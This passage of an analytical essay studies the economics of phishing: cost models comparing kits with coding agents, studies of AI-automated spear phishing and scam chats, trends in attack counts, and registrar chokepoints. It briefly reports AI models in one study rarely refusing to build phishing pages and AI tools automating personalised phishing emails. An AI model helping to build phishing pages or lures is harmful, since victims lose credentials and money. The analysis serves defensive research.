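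When a site is taken down, the attacker still has the page, and putting it up again costs $160 whether a kit, a programmer or an agent produced it. Agents therefore do little to make replacement cheaper in this model. They would matter more if defenders recognised the page itself. If filters recognised a $400 kit after one use, a phisher would pay $56 per victim with the kit, but still $16.20 with an agent that wrote a new page for every site. It is unclear how well agents would avoid recognition in practice, because the AI-written pages that Ji and colleagues studied resembled each other more than kit pages did.

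Takedowns become less effective mainly when they remove only something cheap, such as the web address in the largest attacks that Oest and colleagues studied. If defenders can also take away the server and the means of sending messages, the attacker has to pay the full $160 again, and an agent doesn't reduce that cost.

### Which defences raise the cost most?

The table uses the same model and the same invented numbers to compare defences. It starts from phishers who already use agents and applies one change at a time.

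| Change | Cost per victim, common brand | Cost per victim, unusual target |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | $16.20 | $18 |
| Address, hosting and messages cost 25% more | $20.20 | $22 |
| Browsers block every site as soon as a defender lists it | About $26 | About $29 |
| Earlier detection halves the number of victims | $32.40 | $36 |
| Agents refuse, so phishers return to kits and programmers | $20 | $116 |

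For common brands, halving the number of victims has the largest effect. It raises the cost per victim to $32.40, well above the $20 that phishers paid before they had agents. The agent's 19% saving would disappear if sites reached 19% fewer victims, which here means about eight people instead of ten, or if the other costs rose by 25%.

The row for immediate blocking is based on the assumption that even perfect blocking would stop only about 37% of victims. Oest and colleagues found that, for one brand, this share of victims visited after a site's address reached a defender's feed. To halve the number of victims, defenders would have to find sites sooner as well as block them faster.

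The unusual target is harder to protect by blocking. Blocking would have to cut the number of victims from ten to fewer than two to push the cost back up to $116. A page that only one hospital's staff see may also take longer to reach a blocklist, because fewer people can report it. Refusals by AI models would be far more effective here, since the phisher would have to hire a programmer again. But refusals only work if the phisher cannot find another model that will do the job, and the models in *PhishGen* rarely refused.

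Refusals do little to protect common brands. Even if every model refused, phishers would go back to kits and pay $20 per victim.

### What AI saves on messages

Most published estimates of what AI saves phishers cover the messages rather than the website, so they affect a different term in the cost model. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating an email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) estimates 0.2 to 0.4 cents for emails that draw on a person's public Instagram posts. At that rate, a thousand emails cost $2 to $4, so cheaper language models would reduce the cost of an attack very little.

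The savings are large only compared with the cost of a person doing the same work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looked up a person online, wrote them a personalised email and sent it. They tested it on 101 volunteers, mostly recruited through universities, who were split into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the AI tool, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and corrected.

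Researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, based on timings for only four people. Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds, and leaving everything to the AI cost about four cents per email.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to money (the typical rate at which clicks on legitimate adverts become sales), and that the phisher could otherwise earn an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. On those figures, a personalised attack costs about $215 per victim by hand, more than it brings in, and about $11 with AI. Personalised phishing for modest sums would become profitable, as with the unusual target in the invented example.

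The study is better known for its claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, which seems to come from its most favourable scenario, where 7.9% of clicks lead to money. In that scenario, the phisher makes $338.60 per hour of work with the AI tool, and a human expert makes $6.10. But the profit per email is $5.64 with AI and about $3.08 by hand. Nearly all of the 50-fold difference comes from sending 30 times as many emails in an hour, so it lasts only as long as the phisher has new people to write to and can collect the money that fast. Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

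The comparison is also unfair to the human experts, because it counts 30 minutes of their work for every email. In the experiment, the experts wrote one email and sent it to all 25 people in their group, so they spent a little over a minute per person, about what the study allows for the AI. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group. They are probably right, but the saving then depends on how many people can receive the same message, just as the saving on a website depends on how many sites share the page. The study also counts 15 minutes per recipient for ordinary mass emails, which explains its odd result that these emails never make a profit.

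*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study also led by Heiding, did spread the work over all 112 recipients. It valued the attacker's time at $100 an hour and worked out how much each click would have to earn to cover the cost of preparing the emails:

| Type of email | Time to prepare 112 emails | Needed per click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by hand | 15 minutes | $1.17 |
| Generic, written by AI | 5 minutes | $0.25 |
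| Personalised, by hand | 590 minutes | $13.30 |
| Personalised, AI with human editing | 127 minutes | $4.40 |
| Personalised, fully automated (projected) | 15 minutes | $0.34 |

AI saves phishers 79% on generic emails, or 92 cents per click, and a projected 97% on personalised ones, or nearly $13 per click. At the Russian wage in the later study, the saving on personalised emails falls to about 71 cents per click.

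Coding agents may matter more for building the tool than for writing the emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs cost $16,120 to develop, for 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time. If 2.35% of clicks led to money, a phisher would have to target 10,213 people to recover that. If a coding agent did nine-tenths of the work, the phisher would need only about 1,000 targets, and could profit from a tool aimed at a single company or town.

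AI can help frauds that depend on long conversations more than it helps phishing, because people do most of the work in those frauds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that about 87% of the workforce in romance-baiting scams handles scripted chat, which AI could take over. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested AI on this kind of work for the security company F-Secure, using a scam in which a seller offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. Ten AI models played the seller in 1,200 conversations, and the buyer paid in 737 of them. The whole test cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. But the buyers were also AI models, and Squire left out the cost of setting up marketplace and payment accounts, which a real scammer would have to pay.

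### Does cheaper phishing make phishers richer?

These estimates assume that a victim is worth as much after phishing gets cheaper as before. Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* that easy entry drives the return down. They compare phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. Nobody owns the fish, so boats keep arriving as long as fishing pays better than other work. The stock shrinks until fishing pays no better, and the total catch can end up smaller than it would have been with fewer boats.

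In phishing, the stock is the money that phishers could steal. It grows as people put more money into online accounts and shrinks with every theft. A theft can shrink it by more than the sum stolen, because the victim becomes more careful with the rest. As attacks increase, the total amount stolen rises to a peak and then falls, since there is less money left to steal and people are warier.

Each phisher compares the average return on an attack with its cost, including what the same time would earn elsewhere. While the return is higher, people start phishing or phish more. This continues until the return equals the cost, when the total stolen equals the total phishers spend, including the value of their time.

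If a new tool makes attacks cheaper, the first phishers to use it make a profit, but the profit attracts others until takings fall to the new, lower cost. In the invented example, a site imitating a common brand costs $200 with a kit. If competition has already pushed its takings down to $200, an agent that cuts the cost to $162 gives early users a profit of $38 a site, until newcomers push the takings down to $162. Herley similarly says in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that low-skill jobs pay poorly.

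Herley and Florêncio conclude, surprisingly, that easier phishing reduces the total amount stolen. This holds only when there are already more attacks than the number that maximizes the total. To see why, suppose in another invented example that the average attack brings in $100 minus $1 for every thousand attacks made.

| Cost of an attack | Attacks | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10,000 | $0.9 million |
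| $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million |
| $30 | 70,000 | $2.1 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |

When the cost falls from $30 to $20, phishers attack more but steal less in total, whereas a fall from $90 to $60 raises both the number of attacks and the total stolen. Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing was well past the point where more attacks reduce the total stolen, partly because a survey had found that two-thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. That argument is good for messages imitating large banks but much weaker for fake staff portals at regional hospitals, which few phishers could afford to make. If agents cut the cost of those attacks by 84%, the total stolen from such targets would probably rise.

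### How well does the argument hold up?

Herley and Florêncio needed to show that phishers earn little, but surveys of the time suggested they earned a lot. They objected that surveys rely on a few people's unchecked claims. In one survey for the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers excluded one reported loss of $485,000 because it seemed inconsistent with the person's other answers. Keeping it would have raised their estimate of national identity-theft losses from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The analyst firm Gartner, whose surveys Herley and Florêncio also criticised, replied that its method was sound and had safeguards they had overlooked, according to Virus Bulletin's *MS report finds phishing revenues overhyped* (2009).

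Herley and Florêncio estimated US phishing losses at $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of Gartner's estimate. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those lost money, then multiplied by a median loss of $200. But the median doesn't reflect the few very large losses, which can make up most of a total. Using the mean loss from the same Gartner survey, $886, gives about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio had good reason to distrust that mean, and $270 million is still less than a tenth of Gartner's total.

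A low average return may still be worth having. In a 2009 reply to a post about the paper on a security mailing list, Paul Moriarty pointed out that people in many developing countries can live quite well on less than the American minimum wage. This fits Herley and Florêncio's theory, in which phishers with poor alternatives drive out those with better ones. A return too low to tempt an American programmer therefore won't stop phishing.

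Herley and Florêncio argue that many phishers quit because they earn so little, but stories of easy money keep bringing in newcomers. Experienced phishers can earn more by selling tools and services to these newcomers than by phishing. The kits that secretly copied stolen data to their authors fit this account, and so does EvilTokens, which charged $1,500 to join. If agents bring in many more newcomers, the sellers may gain more than the newcomers do.

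*The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) describes a much more productive industry and compares it to Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker does one step of the job. Some criminals collect bank logins and sell them for an advertised $10 to $100 each, and specialist cashiers empty the accounts. Both descriptions of the industry can be true if entry is easy at some steps and hard at others. Agents make it easier to collect logins, so logins may get cheaper while the people who can turn them into cash keep their earnings.

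Returns may also move in cycles. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, suggests that low payoffs drive some phishers out, which raises returns for the rest and draws new ones in. Herley and Florêncio had considered a similar cycle, like that of predators and prey, but rejected it because phishers can join or leave quickly, while animal populations change only through births and deaths.

Later evidence is consistent with low average profits and a few big winners. Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) quotes an essay that restates the theory and calls cybercrime "a relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority". Oest and colleagues also found that a small share of the attacks they measured drew most of the visitors.

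*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) traced payments to 2,539 cryptocurrency addresses found in phishing emails. Only 215 (8.5%) received anything, with a median of $1,396 and a maximum of $19,463. The average across all the addresses was about $163. These figures cover only scams that ask for cryptocurrency directly, not those that steal passwords or cards. One phisher may control many addresses, so the average per person could be much higher.

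Business fraud is the clearest case where cheaper pages make little difference. A phisher who can steal $130,000, the average loss in the EvilTokens complaints, has little reason to care whether a page costs $2 or $1,000. Agents mainly change the decision to run attacks that earn tens or hundreds of dollars per victim.

In April 2009, Gartner reported that phishers were taking smaller sums from more people. In *Phishing Officially Commoditized*, Hines (2009) read this as a sign of competition, as Herley and Florêncio would predict. In their model, cheaper attacks always lead to more attacks, whether the total stolen rises or falls. A rise in the number of phishing sites is therefore weak evidence that phishers are stealing more money.

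## Has phishing grown as sites became cheaper to build?

Phishing attacks have not risen steadily as coding agents and AI site builders have spread, which suggests that cheaper websites don't lead directly to more phishing. The industry association APWG counted a record 1,624,144 attacks in the first quarter of 2023, before criminals had capable coding agents, and fewer in every quarter since.

| Quarter | Attacks counted by APWG |
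|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 230,554 |
| July–September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| July–September 2025 | 892,494 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

Most of the growth came before 2023. Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks* reports that the quarterly count of phishing attacks more than quintupled between early 2020 and late 2022. AI coding agents can't explain that rise, so phishing can grow very fast without them.

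The number of phishing attacks barely grew in 2025, the first year that security companies saw criminals start using AI site builders. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) gives 3.8 million attacks for 2025, against 3.76 million for 2024. The four quarterly figures for 2025 add up to nearly 3.9 million, so the growth was between 1% and 3%.

The number of phishing attacks APWG counted rose by 13.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second, but from a low base. The total for the first half of the year, about 2.04 million, was roughly 4% lower than in the first half of 2025. All of the second-quarter rise came in June. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), April and May averaged about 322,000 attacks, slightly fewer than the months before them. June had 425,808, the highest monthly figure since April 2023, when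 APWG counted 597,789.

### Reports, addresses, domains and attacks

Organisations that track phishing count different things, and one campaign can count once or thousands of times depending on the unit.

- An *address* is the full link to a page. Attackers can give every recipient a slightly different link to the same site.
- A *domain* can hold several phishing sites.
- A *report* is one entry in a feed of known phishing. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* points out that the same phishing can appear in more than one feed.
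- An *attack* is one phishing site aimed at one brand. APWG counts attacks by the part of the address that all the customised links share.

Suppose a phisher imitates one toll agency, buys 50 domains, puts one site on each, and texts each of 100,000 people a personal link. Four phishing feeds each list every site once.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 |
| Domains | 50 |
| Attacks | 50 |
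| Reports | 200 |
| Addresses | 100,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the real gaps are also large, as with Outsider Enterprise's 100 or more addresses per site.

Counts of phishing reports and phishing addresses can move in opposite directions. In Japan, reports to the national anti-phishing council rose 24.5% in August 2026, to 82,338, while the number of phishing addresses fell 8%, to 39,800, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026). Attackers were heavily reusing host names, and those used ten or more times accounted for about 52% of the reports.

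Attacks are the best of these units for comparing years, but they do not measure how many people are phishing. A phisher who loses a site every six hours and replaces it each time adds about 120 attacks a month, while one whose site survives the whole month adds one. Faster takedowns could raise the count with no change in the number of phishers or victims.

### Interisle's count doubled in one quarter

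Interisle Consulting Group, which studies the abuse of domain names and hosting, produces the other main series. Its *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted 1.96 million attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, up 3% on the year before. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* tables, where Interisle publishes its data, list 4.25 million for the following year. That is a rise of 117%, while APWG's count barely changed over the same period.

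| Period | Reports | Attacks | Domains | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | 958,855 | 661,783 | 553,345 | 1,308 |
| May–July 2025 | 1,917,635 | 1,354,536 | 1,057,969 | 1,537 |
| August–October 2025 | 2,016,654 | 1,298,579 | 1,065,139 | 1,623 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1,861,264 | 1,206,064 | 867,685 | 1,741 |
| February–April 2026 | 1,536,540 | 1,028,332 | 732,837 | 1,610 |
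| May–July 2026 | 2,198,814 | 1,450,117 | 1,129,248 | 1,598 |

(The quarterly attacks add up to more than 4.25 million because Interisle removes repeats when it totals a year.)

The doubling came in a single step between April and May 2025, and attacks then fell for three quarters. The Cybercrime Information Center table for that quarter does not include a reason for the increase. Cheaper and better agents would more likely have caused a gradual rise. APWG (2025) also found growth of only 13% in the second quarter of 2025.

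A change in Interisle's data seems more likely to me than a sudden doubling of phishing. Although APWG's feed is one of Interisle's four sources, Interisle counted about half as many attacks as APWG before the jump. Afterwards it counted slightly more. Interisle warns that adding a data source always raises the number of phishing sites found.

Reports in May to July 2026 were 15% higher than in the same months of 2025, and attacks were 7% higher. The rise was larger when measured against February to April 2026, which was the lowest point in a year. Reports were up 43% from that period, from 1.54 million to 2.20 million, and attacks were up 41%.

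Other growth figures differ just as widely. Another Interisle report, *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2026*, gives a 56% annual increase in phishing attacks. *Insights into Blocklist Feeds and Phishing Detection* (Maroofi and Yousefi, 2025) compares Interisle's 35.8% growth in maliciously registered domains for 2025 with 8.1% from another tracker, the NetBeacon Institute, although the two use several of the same feeds. NetBeacon's figure compares one July with the next, while Interisle's covers whole years.

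### Do the claims about AI fit the counts?

Several security companies have credited AI with a surge in phishing, but measurements for 2025 conflict. Apostol (2026), in *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025*, reports that Cofense, which sells protection against phishing, saw a malicious email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds in 2024. That is about 1.7 million emails a year, up from 750,000. Microsoft detects more than two billion phishing emails a month, so Cofense sees a tiny part of the total, and the doubling may reflect its customers more than phishing overall. In the same year APWG's count was nearly flat, and Zscaler's researchers measured a fall of roughly 20%, according to Help Net Security.

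Cofense also found that 76% of the web addresses used for a first infection were unique. This is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary software can give each recipient a different link.

Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven* gives the highest figure, which comes from a company that sells security training. The figure does not separate attacks in which AI wrote the message from those in which it built the site or did something else. Hoxhunt, another training company, gives figures for AI-generated emails specifically in its *Phishing Trends Report*. These made up 1% to 4% of the threats its users reported until December 2025, when the share jumped to 56%. It fell to 40% in January.

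If those AI emails had come on top of the usual phishing, the total would have more than doubled in December. But APWG counted fewer attacks that quarter than the one before, and its January figure was only 13% above the quarter's monthly average. The comparison between emails and sites is rough, but it suggests that phishers mostly used AI to write emails they would have sent anyway.

The most recent figures, reported in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026), show that Proofpoint's phishing detections grew 1.5-fold worldwide in a year and 4.5-fold in Europe. Coding agents are available in both Europe and America, so cheaper websites alone would not explain why detections grew so much faster in Europe. AI translation might, since it would help phishers most in languages they do not speak. Proofpoint may also have gained European customers or improved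 its detection there.

### What else could explain the 2026 rise?

Reporting changes could account for some of the rise. APWG relies partly on people forwarding phishing emails, which it says mail systems sometimes block as harmful. The number of email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second. More than half of the second-quarter campaigns came in June, when the site count also jumped by a third. That could reflect a burst of attacks or more reports getting through.

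Microsoft's data shows no burst of phishing emails in June. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion in the first quarter (*Email threat landscape*) and 7.6 billion in the second, when the monthly total fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June (quoted in KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*, 2026). Phishers could have sent fewer emails from more campaigns, which cheap personalised messages would make possible. They could also have reached victims by text message. Microsoft saw a sharp rise in phishing emails at the end of September, but APWG's published site counts stop at June.

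Text-message scams fit the data fairly well. Crane Authentication, an APWG member that sells brand protection, saw phishing by text grow 40% between the first and second quarters. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) reported that Crane had seen phishing addresses fall slightly while phone and text fraud rose 15%. Parcel and toll scammers mostly buy their own domains, which is consistent with Interisle's counts. Between its last two quarters, the number of phishing domains grew by about 396,000, almost as much as the number of attacks, which grew by about 422,000.

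That pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that AI site builders drove the rise. Strutt and Piscitello's *Phishing Landscape 2026* lists AI tools among the things that attract phishers to free hosting, but attacks on free subdomains accounted for less than 2% of the increase in the Cybercrime Information Center table. That share would not include attacks by phishers who used an agent to write pages and put them on purchased domains, so it is much weaker evidence against coding agents having driven the rise.

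*Kits and phishing services* are harder to separate from text scams, because the same services often supply both. Interisle analysed 37,000 attacks in one American toll scam, which criminals ran by text through Chinese phishing services. A single service is unlikely to explain the June jump of about 104,000 attacks. Group-IB counted nearly 17,000 pages a month from the Outsider service, so the jump would have taken roughly six new services of that size if each page counted as one attack. The FBI also took action against Outsider in mid-June.

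Agents and phishing services can also contribute to the same growth. If a service's developers used AI, as EvilTokens' developers did, its output would still look like growth in ordinary kits.

### What data could separate the explanations?

Each explanation predicts something different about the sites themselves.

| Main cause of the rise | Variety of page code | Brands imitated | Losses per site |
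|---|---|---|---|
| Phishers using agents directly | More distinct structures | Many more small organisations | Lower, if the extra sites earn less |
| Kits and services | Many copies of a few structures | Mostly brands with ready-made templates | Little change |
| Text-message scams | Copies, if services supply the pages | Toll, parcel and telecom brands | Unclear |
| Better reporting | Little change | More, if new feeds cover small brands | Lower on paper, because the same losses spread over more counted sites |

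*Brands imitated* are the easiest to check, and the evidence is mixed. In Interisle's data, the number of brands barely changed between the last two quarters (1,610, then 1,598) while attacks rose 41%, which looks more like the use of kits than custom pages. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft still tops brand phishing rankings*, reports a similar concentration in data from the security company Check Point, where Microsoft's share of brand phishing rose from 23% to 33% in the third quarter of 2026.

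APWG's data suggests the opposite. It counted 766 targeted brands in the first quarter and 941 in the second, a rise of 23%, while attacks rose 10%. APWG also says phishers keep making pages for lesser-known and regional targets, and Crane reports many organisations that nobody had phished before, particularly in telecoms. Agents should save phishers the most on targets like these.

But those targets hardly affect the totals. Half of APWG's 941 brands suffered five attacks or fewer, at most about 2,400 of more than a million attacks, or 0.2%. Even if agents had built all of those sites, the quarterly count would look the same. Anyone trying to detect the effect of agents should track how many organisations suffer their first phishing attack, using a fixed set of feeds, because a new feed would also bring in new brands.

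*Page code* would be more direct evidence. Ousat and colleagues' method of grouping kits by structure could be adapted to a sample of live pages from each quarter, since a rise caused by kits should consist largely of pages with known structures. A new group of near-identical pages would be ambiguous, because it could come from a new kit or from many phishers asking the same model for the same thing. Feeds of addresses are useful for this only if somebody saves each page before it disappears.

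Measuring losses per site would test whether the extra sites add to total harm, but public loss figures are too broad to divide by APWG's counts. For example, the FBI's total for business email fraud rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to more than $3 billion in 2025, but many of those frauds involve no phishing site. A bank or payment company could get a better measure by repeating Oest and colleagues' study with its own customers. If the number of sites has grown since 2019 but each one now deceives fewer people, total harm may have changed very little.

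## What can domain sellers and certificate issuers still control?

Phishers buy most of the domains they use, so registrars and registries deal with them before any victim does. Interisle classed 77% of the domain names used for phishing between May 2024 and April 2025 as maliciously registered, and Strutt and Piscitello put the share at about three quarters in recent years. A coding agent makes the page cheaper to build, but the phisher still needs an address for it. Unless a free subdomain will do, the phisher usually has to open an account with a registrar and pay. This makes the sale a *chokepoint*, a step that many attackers must go through and a defender controls. Browsers warn people about sites without certificates, but certificate authorities issue them free and automatically to almost anyone who controls a domain, so certificates don't provide a similar chokepoint.

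### Before and after the sale

A registry sets the wholesale price and the conditions for names under its domain ending. A registrar sets the retail price, runs the customer's account and takes the payment. They can charge more for a name, limit how many names one customer buys, or check who the customer is before the sale. *INFERMAL* also describes registries that use machine learning to pick out suspicious names before those names go live, and two registrars that refuse names containing well-known brands.

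After the sale, a registrar or registry can delete the domain, suspend it so that it no longer leads anywhere, or redirect it to a server the registry controls. These steps suit domains bought for phishing but not hacked sites, and they usually come after most victims have visited. Controls at the point of sale can work before the first victim arrives.

### How many new names go to criminals?

The best counts cover domains with generic endings such as .com and .shop. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) accredits the registrars that sell these domains and publishes sales data. The organizations that run country endings such as .de set their own rules and publish less.

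Customers registered 85 million generic domains in 2025. Interisle (2026) found 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists by 18 May 2026, and judged that about 98% of those were maliciously registered. The count includes malware and other scams, so it does not mean one new domain in ten is a phishing site.

Interisle thinks criminals may really have bought 20% of the names. It expects blocklists to add about 1.6 million more by the end of 2026, because some buyers leave a name unused for months. It then adds two-thirds for names that blocklists never catch, based on an ICANN study in which every three blocklisted names led the researchers to two more from the same batch of purchases. This last step is the weakest, because names bought in the same batch probably share a buyer but may not all have been used in crimes. Blocklists clearly do miss a lot, though. Of the more than 332,000 domains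 that the FBI linked to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online scammers, only 56.6% ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle follows.

The study's sponsors include APWG, Meta, and companies that sell blocklists or threat data, all of which would benefit from stricter rules for sellers. Interisle says they had no influence on its findings.

Estimates of how many of these names criminals buy in bulk range from 7.9% to 88%, mostly because of differences in definition:

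| Source | What counts as bulk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Phishing domains with similar names, registered at the same time through the same registrar | 7.9% |
| Interisle, 2025 | Phishing domains acquired through bulk registration services | 37% |
| Interisle, 2026 | Blocklisted generic domains of all kinds, in runs of ten or more at one registrar with gaps of ten minutes or less | 88% |

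The 88% figure may be too high for the busiest sellers. A registrar that sells a million abusive names a year sells nearly two a minute, so names bought by unrelated people could easily form one long run. But Interisle says that the names in a run usually resemble each other and use the same servers, and its method misses small or widely spaced batches. The 37% figure is the most useful of the three for phishing, and it suggests that limits on bulk purchases would leave most phishing domains untouched, unless some of the other 63% came from people who bought many names one at a time.

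Buying domains in bulk does not require AI. The largest bulk purchase Interisle found was 10,848 meaningless names bought from one registrar in a little over five hours, or about 34 a minute. Interisle gives 106 a minute, which does not match its own start and end times. Ordinary software can do this wherever a registrar offers an *API*, which lets programs place orders without a person using the website.

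### What draws phishers to a seller

*INFERMAL*, a study funded by ICANN, tried to explain why phishing domains cluster at certain registrars and domain endings. It used phishing reports collected from August 2023 to January 2024 to identify 28,000 domains that phishers had evidently registered themselves. It then compared the number of these domains at each combination of registrar and ending with 73 features of the seller, including prices, extra services and checks on buyers.

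| Feature of the seller | Malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Each dollar off the registration fee | 49% more |
| Free services such as web hosting | 88% more |
| An API for registering domains or opening accounts | 401% more, or about five times as many |
| Strict restrictions on registration | 63% fewer |
| Faster suspension | Little difference |

If the price effect compounds, as it normally does in this type of model, a $3 discount would be associated with about 3.3 times as many phishing domains. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) reports that phishing domains cost an average of $4.71 to register, compared with $8.62 for harmless ones.

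ICANN warns that these are correlations. They also describe where phishers buy domains rather than how much phishing they do. When one registrar raises its price, some of its abusive customers will probably move to a cheaper one, and this would count as a success in the model. So the 49% figure is a good guide to how far one seller can reduce abuse of its own names, but it probably overstates how much a general price rise would reduce phishing.

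By the cost model's rough estimate, a general rise in domain prices from $4.71 to $8.62 would add $3.91 to the cost of each site. A phisher who spends $162 on a site and reaches ten victims would pay 39 cents more per victim, or 2.4%, which is too little to put anyone off. A toll scam with 37,000 domains, the number in Interisle's sample, would cost about $145,000 more. Price therefore matters most to attackers who use many domains and earn little from each, as text scammers who imitate parcel and toll companies seem to do.

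The finding that faster suspension makes little difference also has a weakness. To avoid including hacked sites, the researchers kept only domains that a registrar or registry had disabled within a month of the first report. Sellers who ignored reports altogether therefore contributed few domains or none. The study is evidence that suspending a name in two days instead of ten does little to deter phishers, who may already have stolen what they wanted. It is much weaker evidence about the difference between suspending names and never doing so.

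Registration restrictions seem to deter phishers more than ordinary customers. In a comparison of phishing domains with harmless ones, restrictions made a domain about 19% less likely to be malicious, while discounts attracted phishers more than legitimate buyers. Enforcement matters too. The registries for Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require buyers to prove their identity, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. Criminals can also use stolen identities to pass these checks.

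Restricting API access may become less effective as agents improve. Some registrars already reserve their APIs for customers they have vetted, but an agent that can operate a web browser could fill in the ordinary order form instead. Limits on what one customer, payment card or new account can buy would apply to both API and web orders.

### Why sellers keep prices low

Registries often discount the first year of a registration and charge more for renewal, hoping that enough customers stay. Some names sell for as little as $0.49. Registrars may sell below the wholesale price to attract people who will later buy hosting or email accounts.

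Criminals rarely renew, so they are bad customers under this plan. One domain ending with more than a million names had a renewal rate of 0.5% in 2025. But criminals buy in volume and keep coming back, and Interisle argues that some sellers profit from this. Its evidence is indirect. Registrars cancel few new names during the short period when they can get a refund from the registry. If criminals mostly paid with stolen cards, registrars would lose money on refused payments and cancel many more names, so the payments are probably real.

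Even a registrar that makes nothing from criminals may have little reason to turn them away if checks cost it more than the abuse does. Victims and their banks bear most of the harm. However, growth through low prices does not always bring much abuse. One domain ending in Interisle's data nearly doubled in size during 2025, to 8.7 million names, while blocklists flagged under 4% of its new names.

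### What happened when Freenom stopped giving names away

Until early 2023, the company Freenom gave away domains under several country endings, including .tk (Tokelau) and .ml (Mali). An earlier study that *INFERMAL* cites found 331 times as many phishing domains under free endings as under paid ones. When Freenom stopped, the price of a .tk name rose from nothing to about $7, which created a natural experiment on price.

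Lim and colleagues counted maliciously registered phishing domains under each ending before and after. The 2024 figures cover only the first ten months.

| Ending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .tk (Freenom) | 10,931 | 1,802 | 52 |
| .ml (Freenom) | 8,868 | 526 | 5 |
| .cn | 9,234 | 2,045 | 7,060 |
| .top | 12,792 | 19,519 | 18,968 |
| .shop | 2,790 | 5,905 | 11,081 |
| .com | 53,795 | 42,376 | 26,949 |

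Phishing under the two Freenom domain endings almost disappeared. The real fall may have been larger, because Lim and colleagues also classed 7,001 .tk domains as compromised in 2022 and only 52 in 2024. Breaking into an existing site does not require a new registration, so this drop suggests that attackers had registered many of the 7,001 themselves.

It is harder to tell where the phishers went. The cheap endings .top and .shop are more likely destinations than .cn. Together they gained about 9,800 malicious names in 2023, while .tk and .ml lost about 17,500. Lim and colleagues say that the phishers moved to .cn, but their counts for .cn fell by 78% in the year Freenom stopped and were still below their 2022 level in October 2024.

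Some phishers may have stopped or bought fewer names. Malicious names under the eight other domain endings that Lim and colleagues list fell by 16% in 2023, which would be surprising if most of Freenom's users had moved there. But APWG, the study's main source, also counted fewer attacks in each quarter after early 2023, so part of that fall may be unrelated to Freenom. Phishers could also have moved to endings outside the ten the study lists, which accounted for about a third of its malicious domains.

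Phishers who lost access to free domains could also use free subdomains. Domain Name Wire notes that Interisle reported more phishing on free subdomains in 2024, the first full year after Freenom stopped offering free domains. Such phishing fell substantially the next year because Google reduced abuse on its blog-hosting service, although abuse grew at two other hosting companies. The timing fits phishers moving from free domains to free subdomains, but no study has followed the same phishers from one to the other.

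China's registry had earlier made a similar change, raising the minimum price of a .cn name from about 15 cents to $10 and tightening its requirements for buyers. Spammers switched to other domain endings. In both cases, a seller could quickly get rid of most of the abuse of its own domains, but reducing total abuse takes many sellers acting together or a rule that binds all of them.

### ICANN's rules since 2024

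ICANN can impose such a rule on generic domain endings through its contracts with registrars and registries. Since April 2024, those contracts have required them to act when they have *actionable evidence* that a domain is being used for phishing, malware or a few related kinds of abuse. Evidence is actionable if it lets the company make a reasonable judgement about the domain. The company must act promptly, but the contracts set no fixed deadline.

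ICANN's strongest penalty is to take away a registrar's accreditation, which the registrar needs to sell generic domain names. ICANN did this to Trustname on 27 August 2026, after spending months trying to get it to act on phishing reports. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) calls Trustname a "bulletproof" registrar. The case shows that ICANN can enforce its rules, but a process that takes months would have little effect on a phisher.

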